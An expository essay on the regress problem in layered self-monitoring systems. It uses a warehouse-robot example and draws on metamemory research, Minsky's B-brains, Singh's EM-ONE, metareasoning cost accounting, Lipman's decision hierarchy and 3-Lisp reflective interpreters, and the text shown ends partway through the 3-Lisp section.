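# Who monitors the monitor? The regress problem in layered self-monitoring systems

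## Why every monitor seems to need another monitor

In a self-monitoring system, one part observes another and reports or reacts when something goes wrong. Psychologists study self-monitoring in people, who notice when they can't recall a name or haven't understood a chapter. Engineers build it into robots, servers and AI programs that have to recover from faults without human help. Both groups face the same problem, known as the monitor regress. A monitor can fail like any other part, so it needs checking, and so does any monitor added to check it.

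### Object level and meta-level

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, set out a scheme for how people supervise their own learning and remembering. They split mental processing into two levels. The object level does the task itself, such as storing a word or searching for a name. The meta-level has the object level's processing as its subject matter and holds a working model of it. (The terms go back to the mathematician David Hilbert, who wrote of metamathematics, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote of metalanguage.)

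Two relations, monitoring and control, connect the levels and are defined by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level and updates the model there. In control, information flows from the meta-level to the object level and starts, continues, stops or alters the process there. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A speaker learns nothing about the other end of the line by speaking, so a system that has only control gets no information about the process it controls.

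In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the meta-level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. They distinguish this from three simpler arrangements. A mechanism may have control but no feedback, or it may be "spylike", with information but no control. Two components may also inform each other, like two heads of department discussing their departments, in which case neither is the meta-level of the other.

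According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on metacognition, Nelson and Narens's definition builds on a feedback loop that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960. The loop tests the current state against a desired state, operates to reduce any difference, tests again, and exits when no difference remains. Every step depends on the test, but the loop has no way to check whether the test itself is accurate.

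*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 36 computer architectures that keep a record of their own processing, and it still takes Nelson and Narens's two-level scheme as its starting point. It cites an earlier survey which found that only about a third of cognitive architectures, programs that imitate human cognition, use any metacognition.

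### A robot with a broken monitor

For example, a warehouse robot might carry boxes from shelves to a packing station. Its planner, P, is the object level and works out the routes. P sometimes gets into a loop. It finds the first aisle blocked and plans a detour, then finds the detour blocked too and goes back to the first aisle. To catch these loops, a monitor, M, reads P's trace, the stored record of its planning steps. M counts how often the same route has come up since the robot last made progress, and stops P when the count reaches a threshold of three.

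A memory fault flips a single bit in M's stored threshold, changing it from 3 to 4,099. P then falls into a loop. M reads the trace and counts correctly past 3, but sends no stop signal. The robot shuttles between two blocked aisles until its battery runs down. Nothing in the robot detects the fault in M, because a healthy monitor also sends no signal when it has nothing to report.

M could also fail even if its code is undamaged. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, distinguishes damage to a monitor's code from a gap or error in the model it relies on. Suppose that M counts two routes as the same only if they match step for step, and P's loop varies by one turn each time. M then works as designed but misses the loop. Kennedy considers this kind of failure more complex because, by her definition, questioning the monitor's own model requires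 an additional meta-level.

The natural fix is to add a second monitor that compares M's threshold with a stored copy. But the bit could just as easily have flipped in the second monitor's code, memory or stored copy.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

A designer who worries about the robot might want to hold all of the following:

1. Every component has a monitor.
2. No component monitors itself.
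3. Monitoring never runs in a circle, where a chain of two or more monitors leads back to its own start.
4. The system has finitely many components.

Claims 1 to 4 are inconsistent, which we can prove by following the chain of monitors upward from P. By claim 1, P has a monitor. That monitor is a component, so it has a monitor too, and the chain never ends. If a component appeared twice in a row, it would monitor itself, which contradicts claim 2. If its two appearances were further apart, the chain between them would form a circle, which contradicts claim 3. So no component appears twice, and an endless chain without repeats needs infinitely many components, which contradicts claim 4. In a robot with ten components, the chain would have to repeat a component by the eleventh link at the latest, counting P as the first.

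Any three of the claims can hold together, so a designer has to give up only one, and the known families of designs differ in which one they choose:

- A fixed top layer, a highest meta-level that no other part monitors, gives up claim 1. So does a trusted kernel, a small component that people examine or verify beforehand and then accept without monitoring it at run time.
- Claim 2 goes when a monitor writes its own steps into the trace that it reads, or when a self-improving program can rewrite the part that does the improving.
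- Mutual monitoring, in which monitors check one another, gives up claim 3.
- A reflective tower, a series of interpreters with no last member, gives up claim 4, at least on paper, since a real machine creates the levels only on demand.

Nelson and Narens's scheme also has a fixed top layer. They say that it could be extended beyond two levels but that they don't need to do so, which leaves the meta-level without a monitor.

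This way of laying out a regress follows *A Uniform Account of Regress Problems* (Löwenstein, 2016), which analyses regress problems in philosophy as sets of five claims, at least one of which must be false. Its main example is the justification of beliefs. If every justified belief rests on a reason, and every reason is a justified belief, the reasons go on forever or run in a circle, unless no belief is justified at all. Much as the designers do, foundationalists stop the chain, coherentists accept circles and infinitists accept an endless series.

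Löwenstein needs a fifth claim partly because he separates two claims that claim 1 above combines, that each thing needs a support and that each support is a thing of the same kind. The distinction also matters for monitors. A plain fixed top layer is an exception to the first claim, since nothing checks it. A trusted kernel is an exception to the second, since it is checked by a proof or an inspection done before the system ran, rather than by another component that can break down in the warehouse.

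An unmonitored monitor may still work perfectly, whereas on the views that generate Löwenstein's regress, a belief without a reason is not justified at all. A designer therefore wants Claim 1 to hold, but can still build the system without it, with some loss of protection.

In *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, Wieland reads the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guardians in two ways. On the first reading, everyone unreliable has a guardian and every guardian is unreliable, so there must be infinitely many guardians. (This step also requires that guardians never guard each other in a ring, an assumption that Wieland's abbreviated version leaves unstated and claim 3 supplies.) But there are only, say, nineteen guardians, so one of the premises is false. The second reading leads to the much harsher conclusion that hiring guardians never gets anyone guarded.

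The harsher conclusion, that monitoring is futile, assumes that a monitor is useless unless something else monitors it. This is usually false. Suppose M is out of order one day in a hundred, independently of when P loops. Then M still stops about 99 loops in 100, even with nothing monitoring it. The regress shows only that some protection will be missing somewhere.

Claim 2 looks the most secure of the four, and the usual argument for it is about independence. Kennedy objects to a single central meta-level because it cannot monitor its own operation independently. If M checked its own behaviour against the same corrupted threshold, the behaviour would pass. But a process can be about itself without contradiction. Perlis (2008), in *There's no me in meta*, calls an arrangement "hierarchical" when the examiner is separate from what it examines and "loopy" when the two can be the same, and he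 points out that loops are common in ordinary language. English speakers discuss English in English, and the sentence "This sentence has five words" correctly describes itself.

"This sentence has six words" is also about itself, but it is false, and being about itself does not correct it. So a component can monitor itself, and a designer can reject claim 2, but it is unclear how many of its own errors the component can catch when the error may be in the part that checks for them.

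### Spares, higher-order monitors and people outside

When the designers of the warehouse robot say that they have "added another monitor", they could mean several things.

The designers may have added a second monitor that reads P's trace alongside M. This spare helps the robot, because when M's threshold jumps to 4,099, the spare's threshold is still 3 and it stops P. But the spare checks only P, so it does not report that M is broken, and M stays broken until the spare fails too. If both monitors run the same code, they will also both miss the loop that varies by one turn. A designer could have the robot compare the two monitors' outputs and raise an alarm when they differ, which would expose M's fault, but the comparator is then a monitor of monitors, and nothing checks it.

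Or they may have built a monitor that reads M's counts and threshold and reports when they stop making sense. Only this kind adds a level in Nelson and Narens's sense and a step to the chain in the proof. The two kinds protect against different failures. A higher-order monitor that finds M's threshold wrong does not stop P from looping unless it can also repair M or step in for it. Backup planners differ from both kinds of monitor. Kennedy describes the classic fault-tolerant design, in which one object level controls the robot's actions and another stands ready to take over if the first fails. This design duplicates the work but does not specify what determines that the first has failed.

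Finally, the extra monitor may be a shift supervisor who sees the robot going back and forth and presses the stop button. In most warehouses, this is the check that matters. It does not make the robot self-monitoring, because the supervisor is not part of the robot, and claim 1 remains false inside the robot. If we treat the robot and supervisor as a single system, the supervisor becomes a component who may be tired or looking away, and the four claims apply to this larger system just as they did to the robot.

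### Two regresses that look similar

Kennedy calls the endless series of meta-levels the "homunculus problem". The name belongs to an older argument, and the two are worth keeping apart.

A homunculus is a little man in the head who watches what the senses deliver and gives the muscles their orders. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky discusses the idea in *The Self*, a draft chapter (Minsky, 2005), and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that one can ask whether there is another little man in the little man's head, and so on. Minsky argues that explaining vision by saying a Self looks out through the eyes only diverts attention from how vision works. An earlier philosopher, Gilbert Ryle, used a similar regress argument against the view that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of planning came before it.

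The homunculus objection does not apply to M. M counts repeats using a few lines of code. It is not meant to explain how P plans, and it has none of P's abilities. The standard solution to the homunculus regress is to make the inner parts simpler than the whole, but M broke even though it is about as simple as a part can be. The monitor regress concerns reliability, and it arises even in a system that its engineers fully understand.

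Deciding how to decide produces a regress because each decision takes time. Before P plans a route, something might work out how long planning is worthwhile, and before that, something might settle how long to spend working that out. The regress would remain even if every component were flawless, since flawless thinking still takes time. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is a regress of control, in which each level needs direction from the one above. The monitor regress instead follows the flow of information upward from each level to the next.

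### Having a monitor and having one that would detect the failure

The strongest requirement a designer could set for the robot is full self-oversight, in which something inside the system checks every component whose failure matters, including the monitors, and would detect that failure. This requirement differs from claim 1 in two ways.

It has a narrower scope. If the robot's decorative status light has no monitor, claim 1 is false, but the gap doesn't matter. Kennedy draws a similar line when she accepts that some gaps in coverage will exist in practice but asks for protection of all components essential to the agent's survival. The gaps to worry about are unmonitored layers, meaning components whose failure matters and that nothing inside the system checks.

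In the other respect, full self-oversight requires much more. Suppose the engineers add a monitor, M2, that checks every second whether M is still running. M, with its threshold at 4,099, answers each signal on time, so M2 reports no fault. Although M now has a monitor, the failure that actually occurred still goes unnoticed. The four-claim argument concerns only whether a monitor exists, not what it can detect. A design can therefore escape the argument, for instance by letting M and M2 check each other, and still fall far short of full self-oversight.

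Research on people shows how wide this gap can be. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students studied items at their own pace and were told to continue until they were sure they could recall every one. On the test they recalled 49 per cent. Each student had a working monitor and acted on its output, but the output was wrong, and it took the experimenters' test to expose the error. Nelson and Narens suspect that people making such judgments sometimes consult what is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to what they will remember later. Their remedy was to have people wait a little before judging, so that the judgment had to draw on long-term memory. Their preliminary results indicated that accuracy improved without a second monitor.

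## Stacks of watchers with a fixed top layer

The most common way to end the regress is a fixed top layer, which may be the second, third or sixth level. The argument is that a few levels catch most problems, and that beyond some point each new level adds more burden than benefit.

### A brain whose world is another brain

Marvin Minsky gave an early version of the idea in *B-Brains*, a one-page section of his 1980s book *The Society of Mind*. He divides a brain into two parts, the A-brain and the B-brain. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the real world. The B-brain connects only to the A-brain, and can sense and influence what happens inside it.

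Minsky lists problems that B might learn to recognise in A, each with a remedy. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A seems confused, B inhibits that activity. B can move A to a higher-level view when A is lost in detail, and back to the details when A is too vague. B can do all this without knowing A's goals. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without understanding all the details of the client's profession.

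The warehouse robot's monitor, M, is a very small B-brain. It has no information about boxes or packing stations, and the same few lines of code would work in a robot that mowed lawns.

That ignorance can also lead B to interfere when A is working properly. If A has to add up a long column of numbers, for example, it may appear to B to be stuck in a loop. Minsky suggests that this is how a person used to more variety might come to find such work boring. The same error can occur in the robot. Suppose a manager sends it down one aisle five times to scan labels at five heights. No box reaches the packing station, so M detects a repeated route without progress and stops P, the planner, on the third pass.

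Minsky writes that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, "and so on". He doesn't say where the series ends or what C would look for, and in the robot it is hard to see what C would do. C could read M's records and find that M had stopped P three times in ten minutes, and that P had gone back to the same route each time. Either P is stuck or M keeps interrupting useful work. The evidence that would settle this is in the aisle, and C is one step further from the aisle than M is. When M's threshold jumps from 3 to 4,099, C can see only that M has stopped intervening. To catch that fault, C needs a specific fact about M, such as the correct threshold, because general knowledge of what loops and confusion look like won't help.

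*B-Brains* also warns that if A and B watch each other too closely, the whole system might become unstable. A one-way stack avoids that danger, but then A cannot report that B has broken down.

### From two brains to six layers

Few people tried to turn *The Society of Mind* into a program. Push Singh, Minsky's doctoral student at MIT, attributed this partly to Minsky's habit of presenting the theory in fragments (*Examining the Society of Mind*, 2003). Singh then tried it himself. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described an architecture, still in development, with several layers of reflective reasoning, and *EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005) presented a working program.

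EM-ONE takes its plan from *The Emotion Machine*, a book that Minsky was still writing. In Singh's version the plan has six layers:

- The reactive layer responds to the outside world with reflexes and scripts.
- The deliberative layer predicts, explains and plans events in the outside world.
- The reflective layer assesses the deliberative layer's reasoning.
- The self-reflective layer compares what the system is doing with a model of its own knowledge and abilities.
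- The self-conscious layer compares the system with others and considers what they think of it.
- The self-ideals layer compares its conduct with its highest-priority goals.

Minsky's example is Joan, who hears a car while crossing a street on her way to a meeting. She reacts by turning her head, then, after some deliberation, decides to sprint because she is uneasy about being late. Later she remembers her injured knee, reflects that the decision was rash, and wonders what her friends would have thought of her if she had been killed.

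The upper layers depend on self-models, which Minsky does not think highly of. In his draft chapter on the Self, he argues that any one self-model works only in some situations, so people need several and must switch among them. He adds that people's models of their friends are often better than their models of themselves. If he is right, the top layers have a worse standard to judge by than an outside observer does.

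Singh stacks layers because it is often difficult to make any one layer work perfectly, and a higher layer can help cope with its limitations. The same reason would justify a seventh layer above the sixth, and he gives no separate argument for stopping at six. He built only the lower three.

### How EM-ONE repairs its own reasoning

EM-ONE controls two simulated robots, Green and Pink, which assemble a table from sticks and boards. It works through "mental critics", small procedures that each detect one type of problem and often suggest a remedy. The critics draw on a library of short coded stories. In one, Green grasps a stick that Pink is holding, and Pink infers that Green wants it and lets go.

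Suppose Green wants to finish a half-built table. A reactive critic finds a story in which an action produced the kind of result Green wants, and proposes attaching a leg. Deliberative critics then use analogies with other stories to predict what would happen next. Green tries to attach the leg and fails, because it has only one arm and somebody else has to hold the table up.

Singh wrote a reflective critic for failures of this kind. The program keeps a trace of which critics called which others and which facts each one asserted or withdrew. When an action fails after deliberation predicted it would succeed, the reflective critic looks for a story in which the same action had a precondition. It then checks the trace to see whether deliberation used that story. If not, the critic treats the omission as the cause and edits the procedure that guided the deliberation, so that the procedure checks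 for the precondition the next time it runs.

EM-ONE's reflective layer does much more than M, which can stop P but doesn't change the planner. The reflective layer traces a bad prediction to a missing step and adds the step. Singh acknowledges that the method assumes there was a mistake to find. He also concedes that a system could have done little about some failures, and that this often becomes clear only after further analysis.

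### What watches the metacritics

Many critics could run at any moment, and running them all would overload the program. EM-ONE therefore has meta-managerial critics, or "metacritics", which choose which of the others to run. Each metacritic detects a general kind of problem and selects a way of thinking about it. When several actions are possible and none is clearly best, one metacritic starts a search for actions with unacceptable consequences. When an action has an unexpected outcome, another starts an inquiry into why the prediction failed. In every cycle, after the robot senses the world and before it acts, a root metacritic calls the available metacritics in turn, and those whose conditions are met call the critics beneath them.

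The metacritics are thus the highest part of the program Singh built, but they have some supervision. After the failure with the table leg, the reflective critic edits a metacritic. The trace records the metacritics' calls along with all other calls, and at least one metacritic has a condition that refers to what another metacritic did earlier. EM-ONE differs from the pure stack in that a lower layer can change the top one.

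But a reflective critic runs only if a metacritic calls it. Suppose that the metacritic for unexpected outcomes contains a faulty pattern that never matches anything. When Green fails to attach the leg, no reflection starts, nothing reads the trace, and the faulty metacritic stays as it is. This is the same problem as the robot with the wrong threshold, though the program is far more elaborate. Singh's diagram of the critics includes a metacritic that responds to failure after reflection by turning to self-reflection, but he did not build the layers that contain the self-reflective critics.

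A stack can have unmonitored parts at the bottom as well as at the top. Every critic in Singh's system works by matching a pattern against stored descriptions, but no critic inspects the matching process. Singh lists opening that process to reflection as an improvement for a later version. A bug in the matcher would mislead the reactive critics, the reflective critics and the metacritics alike.

Singh tested EM-ONE on a single scenario, with critics and stories that he wrote by hand. He suggests measuring the value of the deliberative and reflective layers by switching them on and comparing performance, but leaves this for future work. EM-ONE is therefore evidence that a reflective layer can repair a deliberation, but the test does not measure how much the third layer adds or how much a fourth would add.

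### Where Sloman, and Cox and Raja, stop

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, was a reader of Singh's thesis, and his H-CogAff architecture also influenced EM-ONE. H-CogAff has reactive processes, deliberative processes and, above them, "meta-management", a term he takes from his student Luc Beaudoin. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) justifies the layers as a way to keep the parts simple. A single controller that handled every circumstance would be very complex. It is often better to write several modules, each suited to one class of situation, and add a higher module that monitors the context and switches between them. The higher module can also improve a module that performs badly, or copy and edit old modules to make a new one.

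Sloman accepts that this reasoning applies again one level up. He says the switching decisions may be arbitrarily complex, and higher-level controllers may monitor and adjust them in turn. In principle there can be arbitrarily many layers, but "in practice there will be limits". He refers to earlier work by Minsky here but does not work out where the limits fall.

Sloman's architecture can have a top layer even if the layers could go on, partly because "meta-management", the name of that layer, covers a family of functions, some of which supervise other monitors. The top layer may therefore contain several levels of monitoring. One of the monitors it supervises is the alarm, a module that is always on and usually does nothing but monitor. When an alarm detects an emergency, it can make the whole system freeze or flee. It has to be fast, so it relies on crude pattern matching, which produces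 false alarms and misses. Meta-management determines when an alarm may interrupt, for instance by raising the threshold of an attention filter. A function that regulates alarms is already a monitor of monitors, yet Sloman puts it under the same heading as one that debugs a planner.

Sloman argues that the contents of that box can be wrong, because introspection is a kind of perception and any mechanism of perception can go wrong. Some philosophers have held that people cannot be mistaken about how things seem to them. Sloman accepts this only in the trivial sense that a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports. The reading may still differ from the actual voltage, and what a meta-level registers may differ from what is happening below it. He also describes Kennedy's alternative, in which several meta-levels monitor one another. This answers her objection that a single central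 meta-level cannot check itself independently.

Michael Cox and Anita Raja, who wrote the manifesto for the workshop where Sloman presented his paper, also stop at one meta-level. In their scheme, a system perceives and acts at the ground level, reasons about what to do at the object level, and reasons about that reasoning at the meta-level. In a passage of the manifesto that Sloman quotes, they define metareasoning as "the process of reasoning about reasoning itself", which helps explain why three levels are enough for their purpose. A component that reasons about the meta-level's reasoning is also reasoning about reasoning, so its work counts as metareasoning and doesn't need a fourth name. The scheme classifies processes by their subject matter and, like Nelson and Narens's two levels, doesn't specify how many monitors to build.

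The manifesto also attributes much of the research to "problems of limited rationality", meaning that real systems have too little time and computing power to work everything out. These limits are the best reason to stop adding layers of monitoring.

### What a computation is worth

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the argument into a form that a program could use. Thinking improves decisions but takes time, so a program should treat each computation as an action with a value of its own:

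value of a computation = expected value of the best action after computing − expected value of the best action now − cost of the time taken

The same quantity now appears in models of human thought. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews psychological work that uses the quantity to explain how people choose a strategy, how far ahead they plan and when they give up searching their memory.

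Suppose the robot can take route 1, which needs 60 seconds, or route 2, which needs either 45 or 85 seconds with equal probability. Route 2 averages 65 seconds, so with no more information the robot should take route 1. If it first consults a map of current blockages, it can switch to route 2 when that route needs 45 seconds and otherwise stay with route 1. This lowers the average to 52.5 seconds, a gain of 7.5. If consulting the map takes 4 seconds, the robot should do it, because it still saves 3.5 seconds on average. If consulting the map takes 10 seconds, the robot should take route 1 without checking. It should also skip any computation that could not change its choice of route.

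Calculating the value exactly is usually hopeless, because one computation may be useful only for the further computations it makes possible. A program that worked through every possible sequence would spend longer on the question of how to think than on the problem. Russell and Wefald therefore made some simplifying assumptions:

- The cost of time is separate from the quality of the action and depends only on the length of the delay.
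- The program compares single computations and ignores longer sequences. It values each one as if it would act immediately afterwards.
- Each computation changes the estimated value of only one action.

Each assumption can fail. The second fails if, for example, route 2 needs 40 seconds when two aisles are both clear and 100 seconds otherwise, and each aisle is clear half the time, independently of the other. Checking one aisle cannot change the decision, because even if that aisle is clear, route 2 averages 70 seconds, compared with 60 for route 1. So each check on its own appears worthless, and the robot makes neither. Yet one time in four both aisles are clear and route 2 saves 20 seconds, so the two checks together save 5 seconds on average. If each check takes 2 seconds, the robot misses an average net gain of 1 second. Later models fix this. Oh and Gobet describe one by Callaway and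 colleagues in which the value of a computation includes the future computations it enables.

Even the simplified estimate takes time to make, and the formula does not subtract that time. Somebody could ask whether estimating the value of consulting the map was itself worthwhile, which would restart the regress of deciding how to decide. This matters little because the simplified estimate is so quick that the program can apply it as a fixed rule, without considering whether to apply it. The design works because this rule serves as a fixed top layer.

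Language models have learned to limit their reasoning in a similar way. De Sabbata and colleagues, whose work Oh and Gobet summarise, trained models with a reward that rises when a chain of reasoning makes the correct answer more likely and falls in proportion to the chain's length. The models learned to write shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. How a model balances accuracy against length depends on how heavily the reward penalises each token, the unit of text that the model writes. If that penalty is set wrongly, the model will learn to stop reasoning too early or too late.

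### When a third level costs more than it saves

A monitor's check is also a computation, so the same accounting applies to it. Suppose P falls into a loop on one delivery in ten, and an unstopped loop wastes 600 seconds before a worker notices. Without a monitor, loops waste an average of 60 seconds per delivery. M takes 2 seconds per delivery. It is out of order 1 per cent of the time and otherwise stops every loop immediately. A second monitor, M2, would check M and step in when M is out of order. M2 would also take 2 seconds per delivery and be out of order 1 per cent of the time, independently of M.

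| Levels | Time spent on monitoring | Expected time lost to loops | Total per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| P and M | 2 s | 0.6 s | 2.6 s |
| P, M and M2 | 4 s | 0.006 s | 4.006 s |

M saves more than 57 seconds per delivery. Adding M2 makes the robot slower, because M2 takes 2 seconds to run and even a perfect M2 could recover only the 0.6 seconds that M fails to save.

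The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the monitors fail independently. Each new level can catch only what all the levels below it have missed, so its benefit shrinks by a factor of a hundred while the time it takes to run stays the same. The right number of levels therefore grows very slowly with the stakes. If a loop blocked a conveyor and wasted a thousand times as much time, M2 would save about 594 seconds per delivery and a third monitor about 6, so both would be worth adding. A fourth would save about 0.06 seconds and would not be worth adding.

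Faster monitoring also moves the stopping point. Sloman points out that a robot could not perceive and act at the same time when a computer took 20 minutes to find the rim of a teacup in an image. Today a monitor can run alongside the planner and hardly delay it. If M2 took a tenth of a second per delivery, it would be worth adding even at the original stakes.

Besides taking time to run, M2 can disrupt the robot's work, just as Minsky's B-brain can be a nuisance. Suppose M2 wrongly detects a failure in M on one delivery in 500 and halts the robot for 300 seconds each time. The average delay is 0.6 seconds per delivery, which cancels the whole benefit of M2 even if running it takes no time. A designer who adds levels because each takes little computing time may end up with a robot that often stops for unnecessary checks.

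### Lipman's hierarchy

This way of arguing is suspicious. It starts from the idea that choosing actions perfectly would take too much thinking, but then assumes that the system, or its designer, chooses perfectly how much to think. If the first choice is imperfect, the second may be too, and so may any third choice that governs it.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991) asks in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* whether the series of choices about choices ever reaches a point where another level adds nothing.

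In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent has the number and the rule, so in one sense it already has the answer, but in practice it is uncertain. Lipman treats this like uncertainty about the weather. The agent regards both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible, and thinking means ruling out such impossible states.

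The agent therefore has a third option, which is to test the number on a computer. But the agent may not know how long the test will take, or whether the computer can manage it. This new uncertainty brings new options for reducing it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman writes D₀ for the original actions. D₁ adds the procedures for resolving the agent's uncertainty about D₀, D₂ adds the procedures for resolving the uncertainty about D₁, and so on. He is looking for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the uncertainty about those options.

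He needs surprisingly few assumptions:

- The agent picks whichever option it perceives as best, however mistaken the perception.
- Adding new options to the model does not change how the agent perceives the old ones.
- A single computation can draw on only a limited number of aspects of the agent's uncertainty, though the limit may be a very large infinite number.

The result depends on some restriction like the third assumption. Without one, every set of possible states would have its own computation to test whether the true state was in that set. Any collection of states has more subsets than members, so the computations would outnumber the states meant to describe the agent's uncertainty about them, and no fixed point could exist.

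Lipman first finds that the finite levels D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, even taken together, generally leave out some of the agent's options. For example, a procedure might begin with a computation about the lowest level of uncertainty, continue with one that needs the next level, and go on this way without end. It goes beyond every finite level, so it belongs to none of them, but it is an option for the agent once all the finite levels are in place. The series does include every option under strict limits, for instance if each computation has finitely many possible outcomes and uses finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and the number of steps is bounded.

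To do without those limits, Lipman continues the hierarchy past infinity. He numbers the levels with the transfinite ordinals, which continue counting after all the finite numbers, so the finite levels are followed by level ω, then ω + 1, and so on. He proves that this longer series always contains a fixed point. The proof uses an upper bound on the number of different courses a single procedure can take, depending on the results it gets along the way. The size of the language in which computations give their results sets this bound. Some levels are so high that no sequence of that many steps can reach them from below. No procedure can then draw on levels all the way up to such a point, so nothing new appears there and the hierarchy stops growing.

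At the fixed point, the model includes every option for thinking further, along with the agent's view of each, and the agent simply takes the one it perceives as best. Only the modeller has to work through the hierarchy, once, to show that a complete description exists. An economist can then assume, without contradiction, that people with limited rationality choose the procedure they perceive as best.

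However, the proof does not show how to find the fixed point in a particular case. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, without explaining where they come from or whether they are accurate. Lipman says explicitly that the agent's view of what is best may be far from correct. Near the end, he briefly remarks that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent never resolves all the uncertainty it faces.

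Lipman's theorem is about choosing how to think, so it does not apply directly to detecting failure. Suppose a robot could decide whether to install M2, and it wrongly rated M as almost perfect. It would judge M2 a waste of time and decline to install it. That choice would be consistent in Lipman's sense, even though M would still be broken.

### What the cost argument leaves open

The table has the same weakness, because someone has to supply its numbers. Engineers would normally estimate how often M fails by counting the failures they notice, but M fails silently. Suppose M is out of order 5 per cent of the time, and the engineers notice one such failure in five. Their records show a failure rate of 1 per cent, so according to the table they should stop at M. But loops are wasting 3 seconds per delivery, and M2 would have been worth adding at 2 seconds. Without M2, the engineers lack the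 evidence that they need it. Undercounting failures in this way always favours stopping too soon.

The 0.6 seconds per delivery that M lets through is an average over two very different kinds of day. On 99 days out of 100 the loss is zero. On the remaining day every loop runs its full course, the loss averages 60 seconds per delivery, and nothing in the robot can detect which kind of day it is. That is tolerable in a warehouse. For a machine whose worst day could kill someone, the average loss is the wrong measure, or at least it has to include the harm of a death.

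The most serious gap is the assumption that the monitors fail independently. Suppose one in ten of M's failures has a common cause, such as a power fault that disables all the monitors at once. Then the robot has no working monitor for 0.1 per cent of the time, however many the designers have stacked up. With the expensive conveyor, that leaves an expected loss of at least 60 seconds per delivery, as much as the original robot lost with no monitor. The cost rule correctly excludes another level, because it would fail with the rest. But the rule gives the same result when the danger has nearly gone, so the result does not show whether the remaining danger is large or small.

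So a designer can have good reasons to stop at M and still have no reason to believe that M works. Trusting M requires a separate reason, such as having made it small enough to verify before the robot is deployed.

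## Towers of levels created on demand

A stack with a fixed top layer always leaves its highest monitor unchecked, so another response to the regress is to have no highest level. In the programming language 3-Lisp, every level of a running program has another level above it, whose code can inspect and change the one below. Brian Cantwell Smith designed the language for his 1982 doctoral dissertation at MIT. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), he argues that a finite machine can run this apparently infinite arrangement, and that it is as sound as recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. He returned to the subject in a chapter of *Computational Reflections* (2026).

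Smith wanted programs to reason about their own operations, much as people do when they examine their assumptions or recover from mistakes. He was not trying to solve the monitor regress, but his tower looks like an answer to it, because if there is always another level, every monitor can have its own monitor.

### Programs that run other programs

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Given the expression 2 + 3 × x, it looks up x, does the multiplication, then does the addition. While it works, it keeps two records. The environment lists the names in use and their current values. The continuation describes what the interpreter still has to do with the result it is working on. During the multiplication, for example, the continuation is "add 2, then print the answer". The program being run normally has no access to either record.

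An interpreter also needs something to run it, usually the computer's hardware, though it can be another interpreter. Programmers can write an interpreter for a language in that same language, which is easy in Lisp because Lisp programs have the same form as the data they work on. *Procedural Reflection*, a section of an early 3-Lisp manual, explains why such a "meta-circular" interpreter gives a program only limited access to itself. It produces the same results as the built-in interpreter when it runs a whole program, but it cannot look up the value that the built-in interpreter has stored for a variable such as x.

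The meta-circular interpreter is therefore only a model of the system that runs it. Smith compares this kind of self-description to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the lecture applies to him. The self-description lacks causal connection, which requires that a change in either the process or its description changes the other. Smith illustrates this connection with a magic kingdom where every cake automatically yields its recipe and every recipe its cake.

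The warehouse robot has half of this. When P, the planner, takes a step, its trace gets longer. But if an engineer edited the trace to show a different route, the robot would keep driving along the old one.

### Adding a connection between the levels

Smith builds the tower by adding interpreters to 2-Lisp, a simpler dialect he also designed. In 2-Lisp, the built-in interpreter runs the user's program directly. In the first variant, it runs a copy of the meta-circular interpreter, which runs the user's program. The next variant puts a second copy between the built-in interpreter and the first copy, and so on. 3-Lisp is the limit of this series, with infinitely many copies. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, and the interpreter that runs that one is at level 2. Every level uses the same language.

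So far, the extra levels only slow the program down. Smith connects them by adding reflective procedures. An ordinary procedure runs at the level where the program calls it. A reflective procedure runs one level higher, as if it were part of the interpreter, and receives the expressions in the call, the environment and the continuation. One of the 34 lines of the interpreter's code implements this. A reflective procedure can itself call reflective procedures, so a program can climb any number of levels.

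### A reflective call, step by step

One of Smith's examples computes 2 + 3 × (4 ÷ (x − 1)) when x is 1, which would mean dividing by zero. The program has a way out. If x is 1, it calls a procedure named "punt" with the value 15, which should replace everything after the 2. The answer is then 17. The levels produce it as follows:

1. Before starting on the risky part of the sum, level 0 calls a reflective procedure. This runs at level 1, where it receives the continuation "add 2 to the result". It saves that continuation for punt to use, then sets level 0 to work on the risky part.
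2. Level 0 finds that x is 1 and calls punt. By now the continuation is longer: "divide 4 by the result, multiply by 3, add 2".
3. Punt is also reflective, so it runs at level 1. The state of level 0 has become data, which punt can inspect, store or replace.
4. Punt drops the long continuation and puts the saved one in its place.
5. Level 0 resumes from the changed state with the value 15. It adds 2 and gets 17, without ever doing the division.

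*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives the standard names for the two movements between levels. Reification turns the running computation at one level into data at the level above, as in step 3. Reflection turns data at the upper level into the running computation below, as in step 5. The word "reflection" is also used for the whole ability. Step 4 works only because of causal connection. Without it, punt could rewrite its copy of the continuation, but level 0 would carry on with the old one and divide 4 by 15.

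Many languages have a built-in command for leaving a computation early. In 3-Lisp, users can define one themselves, along with debugging tools and even "if".

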